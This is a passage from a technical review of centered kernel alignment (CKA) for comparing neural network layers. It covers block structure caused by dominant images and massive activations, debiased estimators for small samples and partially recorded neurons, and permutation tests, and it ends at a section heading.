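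**Nearest-neighbour kernels** go further by scoring only pairs of examples that are close together. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) introduces manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), which scores only each example's k nearest neighbours. Closer neighbours score higher, and each example's scores are scaled to add up to the same total, so a lone outlier can't gain extra weight. In a variant of the two-cube test, MKA settled at a high value as the groups moved apart, while RBF CKA kept falling even with a smaller bandwidth.

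MKA's drawback is that it captures almost no information about how distant groups are arranged. If two networks formed the same tight clusters of images but placed the clusters differently, MKA could score them as nearly identical. This may matter more for some networks than others. When Islam and colleagues ran the ReSi benchmark, MKA had the best average rank for vision models, but ordinary CKA again came first for language models.

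## Why do wide and deep networks show blocks of near-identical layers?

The block structure is a large bright square in the CKA heat maps of wide and deep networks. It is odd because every layer it covers still transforms its input. Two studies traced the block structure to a small group of images with unusually large activations.

### Blocks appear when a network is large for its data

In 2020 Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small pictures in 100 classes, using ten random seeds for each design. The deep networks had 32 to 164 layers, or up to 224 on CIFAR-100, and the wide ones had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the usual number of channels. Small networks showed only the checkerboard pattern that comes from shortcut connections. As depth or width grew, a block appeared, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. Its size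 and position varied with the seed. Wide networks without shortcut connections had blocks too, so the shortcuts can't be the cause.

A second experiment tested whether absolute size matters or size relative to the training data. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, but computed every heat map on the full test set. Narrower and shallower networks, which had no block after training on all the data, developed one when trained on less. The block therefore depends on capacity relative to the data. This fits the results on CIFAR-100, where a block appeared only at greater depth, perhaps because telling 100 classes apart uses more of a network's capacity.

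Networks with a block still classify well. On CIFAR-10, a 44-layer ResNet without a block was 94.0% accurate, and a 110-layer one with a block was 94.3%. Among 38-layer networks, those at twice the usual width had no block and were 95.1% accurate, while those at ten times the usual width had a block and were 95.7% accurate.

### One component shared by every layer in the block

The principal-component form of CKA suggested that a dominant first component might explain the blocks. If the first component carries nearly all the variance in each of two layers, the other terms in the sum contribute little, and CKA is close to ⟨uˣ₁, uʸ₁⟩², the squared dot product of the two first components.

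Nguyen and colleagues found that in every network with a visible block, the first principal component explained most of the variance in the block's layers. A heat map of the squared dot product between layers' first components looked much like the CKA heat map. When they removed the first component from each layer's representation, the block almost disappeared. In networks without a block, the first component explained little of the variance, and removing it changed the CKA heat map very little.

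The layers in the block weren't just copying their input. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. If the units in the block had never output zero, its layers would have been nearly linear, but a similar share of units output zero inside and outside the block.

### How much the layers in the block contribute

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these layers help with the task by training a linear probe on each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the image's class from a single layer's activations. Probe accuracy rose steadily from the first layer to the last in networks without a block, but it rose very little inside the block in networks that had one.

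They also took trained networks and removed the groups of layers that the shortcuts skip over, one group at a time from the end of each stage, leaving the shortcuts in place. Networks with a block lost little test accuracy when the deletions came from the middle stage, while networks without one lost more. The loss varied between seeds and appeared to depend on how large and clear the block was.

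The accuracies of the full networks also suggest that the extra layers do little. Going from 110 to 164 layers changed accuracy from 94.3% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 73.9% on CIFAR-100.

### Why the block differs between seeds

For a 38-layer ResNet of the usual width, a heat map comparing networks trained from two different seeds looked almost the same as a map comparing one network with itself. In the larger networks, only layers outside the block resembled their counterparts in networks trained from other seeds. Layers at the same relative depth were also similar across networks of different widths and depths, unless one of the networks had a block.

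This was puzzling because a component that dominates so many layers should reflect something important in the data, and networks trained on the same data should therefore share it.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a few images. When they projected each test image's activations onto it, most images had small values, but a few, which they called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude above the median. The same images dominated throughout a block, and they looked alike. In one 164-layer ResNet they all had blue backgrounds, and in another that differed only in its seed they had white backgrounds. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, the dominant images shared traits such as a clear pink background or large dark spots. Networks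 without a block had no such group, and the images with the largest values changed from layer to layer.

Dominant images explain why layers within a block look alike and why blocks from different seeds do not. The first principal component, written as a list with one number per image, has large entries for the dominant images and small ones for the rest. If the same images dominate two layers, their lists are nearly identical and CKA is close to 1. If a different 10% of the images dominates in each of two seeds, and the first component holds nearly all the variance in both, the correlation between the lists is −0.11 and CKA is only about 0.01.

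In the decisive test, Nguyen and colleagues left the dominant images out when computing CKA for three 164-layer ResNets, without retraining the networks. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block completely in all three, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. The first principal component's share of the variance also fell sharply.

Nguyen and colleagues used solid-colour images to confirm that background colour was responsible in these networks. They filled each dominant image with the colour of its top left pixel. In the network with blue dominant images, plain blue pictures produced even larger activations than the originals, while plain white ones produced much smaller activations. The network with white dominant images showed the opposite pattern, and plain green pictures had no strong effect on either network.

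The block depends on the test images as well as the network. When Nguyen and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, the block still appeared with distorted CIFAR-10 images and with images from CIFAR-100, but the heat maps looked very different with tissue images.

### The block forms early, but its images keep changing

Nguyen and colleagues followed a 110-layer ResNet through 300 epochs, or passes through the training data. The first component already explained most of the variance in the network's layers after about 30 training steps. The heat map showed some structure by the end of the first epoch and changed little after epoch 20.

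Although the heat map looked stable, the representations in the block were very different from their final form during the first half of training, and the dominant images kept changing long after the square had settled. In a 164-layer network, an image that dominated at the end of training had lost nearly all its influence at epochs 120 and 240. Two checkpoints can therefore have the same heat map even though different images produce it. Comparing each checkpoint directly with the final network reveals differences that are not visible in the heat maps.

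### Training a network without a block

If background colour causes the block, making colour less reliable during training should weaken it. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly removed colour channels from the training images and varied their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, the block became much fainter.

They also designed a penalty that acts on the first component directly. For a layer whose first component explains a share s of the variance, it adds this term to the training loss:

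α · max(s − 0.2, 0)

The term is zero until the share exceeds 20%, a threshold they based on networks without a block. Finding the exact component at every training step would be slow, so they updated the previous step's estimate with one round of matrix multiplication. They tried three values for the strength α.

The penalty removed the block, and accuracy rose slightly:

| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
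|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | 56 layers | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 6% of the images | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10, all images | 164 layers | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all images | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 80.5% | 81.1% |

The gains on the full CIFAR-10 set are too small to mean much, but those on CIFAR-100 and on the reduced set are clearer. A large network evidently doesn't need a block to perform well.

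Some common training methods have similar effects. Shake-Shake regularization, which combines parallel branches of a network in random proportions during training, removed the block at every size tested. Pretraining on other data and training on batches of 16 images instead of 128 both weakened the block but left some trace of it in the largest networks. The penalty, Shake-Shake and pretraining each also made networks trained from different seeds more alike. Nguyen and colleagues report slightly higher accuracy for methods that weaken the first component, but they caution against attributing this to the block's absence, since each method also changes training in other ways.

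### A property of the network or of the index?

The activations suggest that the block is a real property of large networks rather than an artefact of CKA's sensitivity to the direction of greatest variance. Dominant images produce unusually large activations in the block's layers, which researchers can measure without CKA. The probes and the deletion tests don't use CKA either.

The removal test supports the second reading. If leaving out 1% of the images can erase a block, we can learn little from the block about how the layers represent the other 99%. Davari and colleagues also trained a wide network to produce a thin network's heat map, which shows that a heat map is weak evidence about the network behind it.

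Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the linear kernel was to blame. They recomputed the heat maps with a cosine kernel and with RBF kernels at six bandwidths, from 0.2 to 10 times the median distance. For a small network, all the maps looked similar. For large networks, the linear kernel gave the strongest blocks, but the dominant images affected every kernel:

- **Linear:** the similarities among dominant images are so large that they swamp all the others.
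- **Cosine:** the lengths of the activations no longer matter, but dominant images point in similar directions, so they still form a separate group.
- **RBF:** each dominant image is far from every other image, including the other dominant ones, because their activations differ in length.

How much this matters depends on how many dominant images there are. In samples of 128 images, a wide ResNet had 14 and a deep one had 2. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant images, no kernel showed a large block, and the maps from different kernels looked no more different than they did for a small network.

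The block is therefore real, but calling its layers "near-identical" is misleading. They represent the difference between a few dominant images and the rest in nearly the same way, and they can differ in how they arrange everything else. However, probe accuracy is measured on all the test images, most of which aren't dominant, so the layers in a block do seem to add little to classification in general. The dominant images need not be the cause, since a network with more capacity than its data requires may have both spare layers and a few images with huge activations.

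### Blocks in Transformers and language models

The 2022 study left open whether language models behave the same way. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) had already found blocks in fine-tuned language models that seemed to mark spare layers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA on twelve tasks and compared layers by their activations at a marker token that the model uses to give its answer. In ALBERT before fine-tuning, layers became gradually less similar the further apart they were. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa and ALBERT had two distinct blocks on almost every task, one of early layers and one of late layers. The late layers also matched between two fine-tuning runs, probably because both runs started from the same pretrained weights.

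Phang and colleagues then removed layers from the top of the models. Without its top four layers, and with no further training, a RoBERTa model that classified Yelp reviews fell from 96.1% to 95.5% accuracy. ELECTRA mostly lacked the late block, and its performance collapsed when they removed almost any number of layers. In these experiments, a bright square in the heat map did indicate layers that could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

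The evidence is weaker for larger models that generate text. In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a block across the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B, while the first two layers and the last differed from it. They took the block as a sign of redundancy and merged neighbouring layers to make the models smaller. Shrinking LLaMA2-7B by 20% lowered its average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks from 66.8% to 61.9%, and shrinking it by 35% lowered it to 51.9%. At 20%, the method beat the alternatives they tested, but merging near-identical layers should have reduced accuracy less.

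Tokens with massive activations may explain such blocks. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) that a single token can create a dominant direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activations, and R the total squared length for all the other tokens. The tokens' combined squared projection onto the first token's direction is at least M, so if M is much larger than R, that direction accounts for nearly all of the total squared length, M + R. Centering barely reduces this dominance, because in a text of T tokens it removes only about 1/T of a single extreme token's activations.

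Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in LLaMA3-8B by removing one part of the first layer's contribution to the first token. This stopped the token's activations from growing, and the dominant direction no longer formed. In two Pythia models, the direction appeared about 1,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run.

Measurements from a dozen layers of Pythia-160M show where a block would be likely. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component's share of the variance rose from 10% at layer 0 to 93% at layer 3, stayed above 87% up to layer 8 and fell to 45% at layer 10. In untrained copies it never exceeded about 5%. If two layers share a first component that holds 93% of the variance in each, their CKA must be at least 0.99, however the remaining variance is distributed.

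Delisle and Tan also ran a test similar to the removal test, but measured variance instead of CKA. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations cut the first component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. In GPT-2, leaving out each text's first token cut it from 97% to 4%. But in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7% after the same step, so leaving out the first token is not a reliable remedy. The effect also appears in DINOv2, an image Transformer, where the share was 96%. It was 4% in a version with extra tokens called registers, which take over the role of the patches with huge activations.

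Ordinary tokens change more from layer to layer than such a component suggests. *OrthoRank* (2025) studied sink tokens, which attract much of a model's attention and often have massive activations. It found that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the sink token points in almost the same direction throughout the later layers, while the other tokens move further from their earlier directions as depth increases.

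In language models, unlike in ResNets, these blocks can appear between different networks. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models of different sizes and found a middle block with an average CKA of 0.98. A few units with massive activations dominated the scores, and masking them moved the best-matching layers closer to equal relative depth. The difference from ResNets would make sense if the same tokens dominate in both language models, because the backgrounds that dominate in image networks vary with the seed. Spare capacity is also a less likely cause in large language models, which usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters.

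Massive activations can't account for every pattern. In the Llama-2 chat models described earlier, the first component stayed nearly constant while CKA fell sharply at certain layers. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) proposes that, in networks trained on a selected range of data, late layers are similar because simple early features already separate the examples, which leaves little need to rearrange them. High similarity doesn't always mean that later layers add nothing. In *IAFormer* (2025), a Transformer for particle-collision data, the last four layers had a CKA of 1 with one another, but performance still improved steadily through all the layers.

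Blocks also don't appear in every model, even among models of the same kind. Masked diffusion language models, for example, generate text by filling in hidden tokens over several rounds. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) found that layers 6 to 12 of one such model had an average CKA of 0.998 with one another and low similarity to the first five layers. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that in another, LLaDA-8B, nearby layers were the most alike and similarity fell with distance. Recomputing both similarity maps without the tokens that have the largest activations would show whether the two models really process text differently or differ only in a few extreme tokens.

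## How do small samples distort CKA, and how is the bias corrected?

A few extreme images or tokens can raise CKA between layers that otherwise have little in common. Having too few examples also raises CKA, even when none of them is unusual. Two unrelated layers should score 0, but the standard formula gives them a higher score on almost any sample, and for very wide layers the score can approach 1. When researchers observe only some of a system's units, as in brain recordings, CKA can instead be too low.

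### Why unrelated data score above zero

The diagonal of a Gram matrix holds each example's dot product with itself, which is a sum of squares and so can't be negative. CKA multiplies two Gram matrices entry by entry, so the diagonal products are positive whether or not the layers are similar. For unrelated layers, the off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive and tend to cancel.

The size of the error is easy to work out for pure noise. Suppose that every activation in X and Y is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn from a normal distribution. Centering makes little difference here, so the calculation leaves it out:

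1. Each diagonal entry of K averages p1 and each diagonal entry of L averages p2. The n diagonal products therefore add about n·p1·p2 to the numerator, and the other products add nothing on average.
2. The squared diagonal entries of K average p1² + 2p1, and the squares of its n(n − 1) other entries average p1. Together they make ‖K‖² about n·p1(p1 + n + 1).
3. The same holds for L, and dividing gives the approximate score:

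CKA ≈ √(p1/(p1 + n + 1)) · √(p2/(p2 + n + 1))

For 1,000 examples and two layers of equal width, the results are:

| Units per layer | Typical diagonal entry | Typical size of other entries | CKA of unrelated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.91 |

In the widest layers, the diagonal entries of both Gram matrices are much larger than the off-diagonal entries, so both matrices are close to multiples of the identity. RBF CKA approaches 1 at very small bandwidths for the same reason.

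Statisticians encountered this problem before machine learning researchers did. *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* reports that Smilde and colleagues found high RV coefficients in almost every comparison in a gene activity study that had far more measurements per sample than samples. They derived the approximation above to explain these high coefficients.

Small samples inflate CKA less for trained layers than for noise because trained units are correlated. For normally distributed activations, the same calculation works for correlated units if the participation ratio replaces the width. On 1,000 examples, two unrelated layers of 4,096 units, each with a participation ratio of 20, would score about 0.02, while noise of the same width would score 0.80. A heat map of biased scores can therefore partly reflect how many components carry each layer's variance.

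### Brain recordings with the images shuffled

Brain recordings usually have many features and few examples, because showing each image to a person in a scanner takes time. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how this affects comparisons between brains and networks. They first compared a fixed random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Biased CKA rose with the number of columns. The approximation gives a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. Debiased CKA, which uses the corrected formula described below, stayed near zero.

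Murphy and colleagues then used recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. Some recordings came from fMRI, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, and others from MEG, which measures magnetic fields around the head. They used three people for each method, with 720 photographs for fMRI and 1,854 for MEG. They ran the same photographs through ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a network whose stages imitate regions of the visual cortex.

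As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that each photograph was paired with the response to a different one. This destroys any real match, so a good index should fall to zero. For fMRI, biased CKA was only slightly higher with the correct order than with the shuffled one, and for MEG the two scores were equal. Debiased CKA was near zero for all the shuffled data. With the correct order, it was small but positive for fMRI and still near zero for MEG.

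Debiasing also changed the pattern across layers. Biased CKA with the primary visual cortex (V1) rose towards the later layers of both networks, even for shuffled data. Debiased CKA matched early visual areas with early layers and later areas with later layers, as previous studies using other methods had found.

The size of a brain region also affects its score. V1 had 997 voxels on average, and a face-responsive region on the left side had 112. If both contained pure noise, the approximation would still give V1 about twice the face region's score against the same network layer.

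Murphy and colleagues suggested that biased CKA responds partly to the general structure of brain activity, because shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers. The participation ratio may explain this difference more simply. Shuffling the images leaves the correlations between voxels intact, so the participation ratio and the inflation stay the same. Random numbers have no such correlations, which gives them a higher ratio and a higher score. This would also explain why the scores didn't change when Murphy and colleagues gave the random numbers each voxel's mean and spread.

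The networks and the brain signals may still have something in common despite the MEG result. Murphy and colleagues used 39 sensors at the back of the head and one method of cleaning the data, and they expect less noisy recordings to make a match easier to detect.

The same problem can affect tests of whether one language model was built from another, which often compare wide layers on few texts. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examined such tests and found that biased CKA was high even for unrelated random representations, and that debiasing removed most of the similarity. The bias matters much less with plenty of data. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units on 25,000 examples, a setting where the biased CKA of pure noise would be no more than 0.08. In its shuffled control, debiased CKA was at most 0.00054.

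### The unbiased estimator

Song, Smola and colleagues corrected the bias in HSIC, the numerator of CKA, in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007). Their estimator leaves out every product in which an example meets itself:

HSIC_u(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·1ᵀK̃L̃1/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Here K̃ and L̃ are the uncentered Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 is a column of n ones. Each of the three terms has its own job:

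- **tr(K̃L̃)** adds up the products of matching entries, as ordinary HSIC does, but without the diagonal.
- **1ᵀK̃L̃1** multiplies each row total of K̃ by the matching row total of L̃ and adds up the results. Subtracting it removes the effect of examples that score high or low with every other example.
- **(1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)** is the product of the two grand totals. Adding it back makes up for the overall mean, which the row totals remove twice.

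The row totals and grand totals perform the centering, and the divisors come from counting sets of examples. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula from three averages, taken over all sets of two, three and four different examples. Rewriting these averages as ordinary matrix sums produces the factor 1/(n(n − 3)) and the other divisors. The estimator therefore needs at least four examples. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) gives both the standard and unbiased formulas and notes that the bias of the standard one shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

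Debiased CKA uses HSIC_u in the numerator and in both parts of the denominator. The three small representations from the section on the formula show how much this can change a score. For X and Z, the terms are −256, +267 and −400, which sum to −389. For X with itself they are 912, +267 and −400, which sum to 779, and Z with itself gives the same total. The factor n(n − 3) cancels:

| Pair | Biased CKA | Debiased CKA |
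|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| X and Z | 0.11 | −0.50 |

Without the diagonals, the numerator is no longer a sum of squares, so the debiased score can fall below zero. An equivalent version by Székely and Rizzo sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero, subtracts slightly adjusted row and column means from the other entries, and adds back an adjusted overall mean. Debiased CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting matrices, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

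A negative score usually means the sample shows no similarity, not that the layers are opposites. For unrelated data, the debiased score typically differs from zero by about √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.7 for four examples but only 0.0014 for 1,000. Chance could therefore easily explain the −0.50 for X and Z.

Gröger and colleagues found that debiased CKA closely matches a score calibrated with permutation tests, which the next section covers. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) used debiased CKA to compare a language model's activations for 1,024 captions with an image model's activations for the matching pictures. The score was 0.410 when they averaged the language model's activations over the text it wrote about each caption, and 0.184 when they averaged over the prompt. On a sample this small, biased CKA would have inflated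 both scores.

Smilde and colleagues had proposed a simpler correction for the RV coefficient. Their **modified RV coefficient** sets the diagonals of the two Gram matrices to zero and takes the cosine similarity between the resulting matrices. Like debiased CKA, it ranges from −1 to 1. *Integrating functional genomics data using maximum likelihood based simultaneous component analysis* used it to check how well several methods recovered known structure from simulated data. The modified coefficient also stayed near zero in Murphy and colleagues' random-matrix test, but they note that it works only with the linear kernel.

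The modified coefficient can still be too high if the researcher centers the features first, because centering spreads each example's score with itself over the rest of its row and column. With 20 examples and two unrelated layers of 10,000 random features, the off-diagonal entries of both tables average −500, with a standard deviation of about 95. Both tables are nearly constant away from the diagonal, so the modified coefficient is about 0.97. HSIC_u avoids this because its centering accounts for the missing diagonal.

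### Averaging over small batches

The bias is worst when researchers split a large data set into batches to save memory. For two unrelated layers of 1,000 random features, biased CKA would be about 0.09 on 10,000 examples but 0.80 on a batch of 256. Averaging the scores across batches wouldn't remove the bias, since every batch's score is biased in the same way.

The minibatch method of Nguyen and colleagues, from the section on the formula, avoids this by using HSIC_u and dividing only at the end. With Kᵢ and Lᵢ as the Gram matrices of batch i, it computes:

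minibatch CKA = mean HSIC_u(Kᵢ, Lᵢ) / √(mean HSIC_u(Kᵢ, Kᵢ) · mean HSIC_u(Lᵢ, Lᵢ))

Nguyen and colleagues proved that each average over batches approaches the value for the full data set as the number of passes through the data grows. HSIC_u on the full data is an average over every set of four different examples. When the data are split into batches at random, every such set has the same chance of landing in one batch, so the expected batch average equals the full value. Nguyen and colleagues made ten passes through the test data, with a new random split each time.

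The guarantee depends on averaging across batches before dividing, because an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The proof also assumes random batches, so it wouldn't apply if each batch contained a single class of images. Small batches cause another problem when CKA is part of a training loss, as a later section explains.

### When only some of the units are visible

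Debiased CKA corrects the bias from using a limited number of images, but not the bias from recording a limited number of neurons. An electrode array in a monkey's brain, for example, picks up a few hundred of the many neurons in a region. Chun and colleagues showed that the missing neurons make the debiased score too low on average.

The cause resembles the diagonal problem, but it involves units instead of examples. In linear CKA, ‖YᵀX‖² adds up the squared covariances between the units of one sample and the units of the other. In the denominator, ‖XᵀX‖² does the same for pairs of units within one sample, which includes each unit paired with itself. Suppose that two researchers each record Q different neurons from the same region, with enough images to ignore the bias described so far. The true CKA is 1. Let every neuron have a variance of 1, and let c be the average squared covariance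 between two different neurons:

1. The two researchers recorded different neurons, so the squared covariances in the numerator average c.
2. Within one sample, Q of the Q² pairs match a neuron with itself, and each of these contributes 1. The average is therefore c + (1 − c)/Q, which is higher than c.
3. The participation ratio γ of the whole region equals 1/c. The average within one sample is therefore too large by a factor of 1 + (γ − 1)/Q.

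For two regions a and b, the debiased score is on average about the true CKA multiplied by:

1/√((1 + (γa − 1)/Qa)(1 + (γb − 1)/Qb))

The table gives the expected score when the true CKA is 1 and the participation ratio is 300:

| Neurons recorded | Both systems sampled | Only one system sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 6,000 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

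Adding more images doesn't reduce the bias, because the number of images doesn't appear in the formula. A region with a higher participation ratio needs more neurons, so two regions that match a network equally well can get different scores.

Chun and colleagues point out that debiased CKA is independent of the number of features only when the true CKA is zero, since a factor that shrinks CKA leaves zero unchanged. Murphy and colleagues had observed that debiased CKA stays at zero for random matrices of any width, and took this as evidence that it no longer depends on the number of features in general.

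Their own correction leaves out every term that pairs a neuron with itself or an image with itself. This changes only the denominator when the two systems have different neurons, but the numerator needs it too when a study compares two recordings of the same neurons.

They tested the corrected score on recordings from two monkeys, with about 1,000 electrodes in each, covering three stages of visual processing (V1, V4 and IT). First they split the electrodes in one region of one animal into separate groups, which should agree almost perfectly. The biased and debiased scores were both well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected score was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

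The comparison between animals also changed how the researchers judged the networks. ResNet18 and CORnet-S matched V1 better than IT, but the two monkeys' IT regions also matched each other less well than their V1 regions did, by a similar factor. Relative to the agreement between animals, the networks did about equally well in all three regions, so their lower IT scores don't necessarily mean that they are worse models of IT. This was hard to see without the correction, because the scores for V4 and IT were still rising when the researchers used every electrode.

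In simulations, Gröger and colleagues found that Chun and colleagues' corrected score varied widely around zero for unrelated data. When the two representations shared a real signal, the score stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues attributed this to a failure to remove the inflation that comes with width. Another possible reason is that debiased CKA estimates the similarity of the recorded units, whereas the corrected score estimates the similarity of the populations those units came from.

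Kang, Canatar and Chung use principal components to explain the same shortfall in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. With few neurons, each measured component mixes several true ones, so it matches the other system's components less closely.

This blending distorts strong components less than weak ones. In the simplest case, where one component stands out and all the others have equal variance, the measured component keeps some of its true direction only if its variance is more than 1 + √(n/Q) times that of the others, where n is the number of images and Q is the number of neurons. With 1,000 images and 250 neurons, its variance must be more than three times that of the others. Below that threshold, the measured direction is almost unrelated to the true one. Kang and colleagues tested their more general theory on ResNet18 by replacing a layer's units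 with a smaller number of random mixtures of them. The predicted match between true and measured components agreed with the observed one.

They also proposed a way to reverse the blending. They assume that the true component variances fall off as a power law, estimate how fast they fall from the recording, and calculate how much blending that would cause. They then search for the true matches, each between 0 and 1, that would best reproduce the measured ones. This method can recover only the strongest components, and its results depend on the power-law assumption. The correction by Chun and colleagues doesn't need that assumption, but it gives only a single score, so it doesn't show which components the recording has lost.

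Unit sampling is mainly a problem for brain recordings. A researcher can record every unit in a layer of an artificial network, so there are no missing units to correct for. In a comparison between a brain and a network, only the brain's factor applies, as in the last column of the table. Unit sampling also affects a network if a researcher keeps only a random subset of its units to save memory.

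### Why no formula is right on average

These corrections don't make CKA exactly unbiased. They can make the estimate of each HSIC term unbiased, but CKA divides one term by the square root of the product of the other two, and a ratio of unbiased estimates isn't generally unbiased. Chun and colleagues found that this remaining error was much smaller than the error from missing neurons.

Xiong and colleagues proved that no other formula can remove this bias in every case. Their proof uses two artificial systems. In the first, every unit responds to the inputs with the same pattern, A. In the second, a fraction q of the units respond with A and the rest with an unrelated pattern, B. The true CKA between the two systems is q/√(q² + (1 − q)²).

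Suppose a researcher observes one unit from the second system, and that unit has pattern A with probability q and pattern B with probability 1 − q. The average result of any formula for estimating CKA is then q times its average value for A plus (1 − q) times its average value for B, which is a straight line in q. The true CKA is a curve, so the two can't agree over a whole range of q. With N units, the formula's average is a polynomial in q of degree at most N. The true CKA isn't a polynomial because it contains a square root, so no formula based on a finite number of units can match it on average over a whole range of q.

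The **centered kernel distance** (CKD) avoids the division. Its square uses the same three terms as CKA:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2·HSIC(K, L)

Here each Gram matrix is first divided by its number of units. Since the terms are only added and subtracted, unbiased estimates of each term give an unbiased estimate of the total. Xiong and colleagues use Song and colleagues' estimator to compare different systems and Chun and colleagues' estimator to compare each system with itself.

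They also proved a limit on how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Let ε = 1/n + 1/Q₁ + 1/Q₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of units observed in the two systems. The variance is at most a constant times:

CKD² · ε + ε²

The constant depends on how extreme the units' responses can be, but the formula doesn't include the dimension of the inputs, which is unusual. Estimating one neuron's response to every possible image, for example, would require exponentially more images as the number of ways they can vary grows. Similar systems are also easier to measure, because the first part of the formula shrinks as CKD does.

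With 10,000 images and 100 neurons from each system, ε in this bound is 0.0201. Using ten times as many images would lower ε only to 0.0200, while doubling the neurons would halve it. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of images and neurons about equal, unless one costs much more to collect. Their tests on random networks, trained image networks and monkey recordings showed the expected pattern.

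Noise that several neurons share adds a separate bias, which more images or neurons can't remove. Xiong and colleagues remove it by showing each image twice and multiplying only responses from different showings. One showing is enough if the noise is independent across neurons.

Unlike CKA, CKD depends on the overall scale of the activations. If one network is a copy of another with every activation doubled, their CKA is 1 but their CKD is well above zero. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may be undesirable and don't recommend CKD as a general replacement. For a fully observed network and a few thousand examples, debiased CKA is usually the more practical choice, since its remaining bias is small and it is unaffected by scale.

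## When is a CKA score more than chance or shared input structure?

Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated data, but a single score can still be above zero by chance. A score too high to be chance can still be weak evidence of what two networks have learned, because networks that process the same photographs may only be preserving similarities already in the photographs. Shuffling the data can rule out chance but not the influence of the inputs, which requires a different control.

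### The permutation test

A permutation test compares a score with the scores that the same two representations give when their rows no longer match:

1. Compute CKA for X and Y with the rows in the correct order.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that X's response to one picture sits beside Y's response to another.
3. Compute CKA again and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
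5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the original. If there are c of them among K shuffles, the p-value is (c + 1)/(K + 1).

A small p-value means that random pairings rarely score as high as the correct one. The extra 1s count the correct pairing as one of the possible pairings, so with 500 shuffles the p-value can't fall below 1/501, or about 0.002.

The small representations X and Y from the section on the formula have a CKA of 0.99, but this test does not distinguish that score from chance. Four rows have only 24 possible orders. Eight of them keep examples 1 and 2 on the opposite side from 3 and 4, and all eight give a score of 0.99 or more, so the p-value is 8/24, or one in three.

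The average score over all shuffles is exactly √(γxγy)/(n − 1), where γx and γy are the participation ratios of the two centered representations. For X and Y, this gives 0.41. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to 1995 work on the RV coefficient by Kazi-Aoual and colleagues. Tests of independence based on HSIC also predate the use of CKA on neural networks. They shuffle the data in the same way, or approximate the distribution of shuffled scores with a gamma curve to save time.

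The permutation test assumes that the rows would be interchangeable if the two representations were unrelated. Rows from the same group, such as tokens from one text or frames from one video, break this assumption because they resemble one another. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend either shuffling rows only within each group or shuffling whole groups.

### Significance and size

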